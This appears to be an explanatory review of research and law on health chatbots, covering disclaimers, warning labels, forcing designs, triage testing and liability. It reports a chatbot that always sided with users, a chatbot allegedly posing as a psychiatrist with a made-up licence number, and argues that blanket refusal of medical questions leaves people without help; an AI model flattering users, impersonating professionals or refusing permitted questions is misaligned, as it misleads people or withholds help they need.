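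Specialists rated the chatbot's reports much more useful than those for other patients, which gave only age and sex. The researchers detected no difference between the notes doctors wrote for the two groups of patients. They take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it also means the notes don't show that the chatbot improved the doctors' decisions.

Asking more questions may not help if the patient's account is biased. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six LLMs were much less accurate when simulated patients had biased beliefs about their illness. Adding a second model designed for reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy. This is promising, but real patients' biases may be harder to correct for than simulated ones.

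### Warnings and disclaimers

People who trust a chatbot too much might be more careful if it reminded them of its limits, but models now do this less often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers stating that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025.

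The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, so the older practice was not consistently cautious. The researchers also sent their questions through the developer interface, so they would not have seen a permanent notice under a chat window.

AI models still very often advise people to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 questions that patients had asked online. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and this advice was more insistent in more urgent cases.

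Three of the models explicitly told patients to see a professional in 88% or 89% of their answers. But a doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice was enough, at least at first, for 77 of the 227 questions, so each of these models must have referred at least about 50 of those 77 patients. Advice that appears in nearly every answer can't help readers tell which answers are wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users stop noticing repeated disclaimers, or even take them as a sign of honesty.

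*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better. All 500 participants looked at the same sample health conversations. One group saw only the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Average trust in LLMs for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about LLMs in general, but explaining how LLMs work made no clear difference.

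The researchers expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM, but confidence was, if anything, slightly lower (3.85 compared with 3.97). Learning that errors are hard to spot is a good reason to feel less sure, so this isn't necessarily a failure. A bigger limitation is that participants never had to decide whether to believe a particular answer. The cards may have made them doubt good advice as much as bad.

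Lower trust may not change what people do, either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered their trust slightly, but they remained about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but a label is no substitute for a less sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest designing chatbots to offer several perspectives or to ask questions before they take a side.

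### Making people think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. Some versions showed the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made people choose an answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

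| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct instead of 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing designs reduce reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

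People found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. A person at home with a worrying symptom rarely has such an easy way to check the AI's answer.

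Doctors may gain little from committing to an answer first if the AI is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians used a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss cases with them. Those who could use it from the start scored 85% overall, and those who had to answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who used it from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Both groups did better overall than the 75% that doctors scored before consulting the AI. There was little bad advice to catch, because the researchers had not planted any errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it.

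The doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the answers seem to have influenced its analysis. So someone who wants an independent second opinion would do better to write down their own view and show it to the AI only after it has answered.

A warning about a particular answer seems more promising than a delay before every answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored higher when shown a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other LLMs. The ratings apply one of Lange's conditions, that people should reconsider when a comparably reliable source disagrees. The trial had only 72 physicians, so the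 true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 percentage points. The planted errors may also have been easier for the three LLMs to detect than the mistakes that LLMs tend to share.

### Testing before release

Developers can also find dangerous errors before the public does. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that their employer, Verily, made to advise people on how urgently to seek care. Before the test, they froze the chatbot's version and set limits for each kind of error. Simulated patients then described 772 invented cases to the chatbot, and panels of doctors judged how urgent each case was without seeing the chatbot's advice.

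| Error | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated an urgent case as less urgent | under 5% | 6.9% |
| Recommended self-care to someone who needed a routine appointment | under 15% | 18.4% |
| Rated a case as more urgent than it was | under 30% | 11.0% |

The chatbot met neither limit for under-triage, and the researchers concluded that it needed more work and a study with real users before wider use. They had set the limits beforehand, so they couldn't decide afterwards that 6.9% was good enough.

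But the company still chose the limits, which involve a value judgement about how many missed emergencies are acceptable. In an independent evaluation, someone with no stake in the product would set the limits and write cases the developer had never seen. They would need access to the version the public will use and the right to publish a bad result. They would also have to repeat the tests after major updates and include ordinary conversations, because a test's format can change how many emergencies a model seems to miss.

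Unlike simulated cases, trials with real users can show whether people mention the important facts, understand the answer and act on it. If researchers randomly assign some people to the chatbot and others to whatever they would normally use, a trial can also show whether the chatbot leaves people better off.

However, few questions from real users concern emergencies. A chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies would still handle 59 in a row correctly about 5% of the time, so testers need at least 59 emergencies without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. If one question in a hundred concerns an emergency, that would take about 5,900 questions. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 emergencies without a miss, or about 30,000 questions. Testing a chatbot on rare emergencies takes much less work with invented cases, while trials are better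 for finding out what people do with its advice.

### Who answers for bad advice

US states have acted mainly against chatbots that are passed off as human or licensed. California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (LegiScan, 2025) bans AI products from using terms that imply a licensed human professional is providing the advice. Each use of such a term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can go to court to stop it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. It doesn't cover whether the advice is right, so a chatbot clearly labelled as software could mistake a stroke for a migraine without breaking it.

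Seven other states passed chatbot laws in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Most of these laws require a chatbot to tell users that it is AI, a disclosure much like the basic banner that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Pennsylvania instead sued the maker of Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state doesn't have to prove that any patient was harmed, but no court had ruled on the case when Manatt Health described it.

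Whether a chatbot needs approval as a medical device depends largely on its purpose. US law treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for its recommendations. It did not exempt software that advises patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines devices by the manufacturer's intended purpose. If software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an outside body generally has to assess it before sale.

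Companies therefore have a strong reason to say that their chatbots aren't for diagnosis. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet when Ramaswamy and colleagues asked it whether a patient should go to the emergency department, it answered. A company's statement doesn't settle the legal question, because the FDA can also consider how a product is designed and marketed.

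The law on compensation is less developed. In 2026, US state legislators introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools, but none had passed when Manatt Health published its review. Injured patients therefore rely mainly on general rules such as negligence, under which a doctor who carelessly follows bad AI advice can be liable. One bill would stop AI companies from avoiding responsibility by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI.

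A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless. They will still have to show that the software was defective and caused their injury, and courts may have to decide whether one wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that go on the market after that date.

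A New York bill would go further than the laws against impersonation by barring chatbots from giving substantive advice that a human would need a licence to give (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Users could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology to others. According to the law firm Dechert, a notice that the chatbot is AI would not protect the operator from liability. The bill reached the floor of the state Senate in March 2026.

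The bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a chatbot claiming to be a doctor should face the same standard as a person who makes that claim. This is a good argument against impersonation, but the bill as Yolin describes it would also cover a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor.

### What caution costs

A company that could be sued for any substantive medical advice might stop its chatbot from answering medical questions. People with a good doctor would lose little, but many people use AI because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. If the chatbot only tells them to see a doctor, they may be left without any advice.

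Suppose 100 people have symptoms of a heart attack, and only 40 of them would go to hospital without being told to. A chatbot correctly tells 92 of them to go and wrongly reassures the other 8. About 55 of the 92 would otherwise have stayed at home, and about 3 of the 8 would otherwise have gone to hospital. Many people ignore advice to seek emergency care, but if even a quarter of the 55 follow it, about 14 more people go to hospital because of the chatbot, while about 3 stay at home because of it.

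If instead 95 of the 100 would have gone anyway, the chatbot keeps about 8 of them at home and persuades only one more person to go. A rule that makes chatbots refuse such questions could therefore protect people who already know when to seek care but harm those who don't.

Lawsuits would give companies a one-sided view of this trade-off. People whom the chatbot wrongly reassured could show a court what it told them, but people who stayed at home because it refused to answer might never know that it could have helped.
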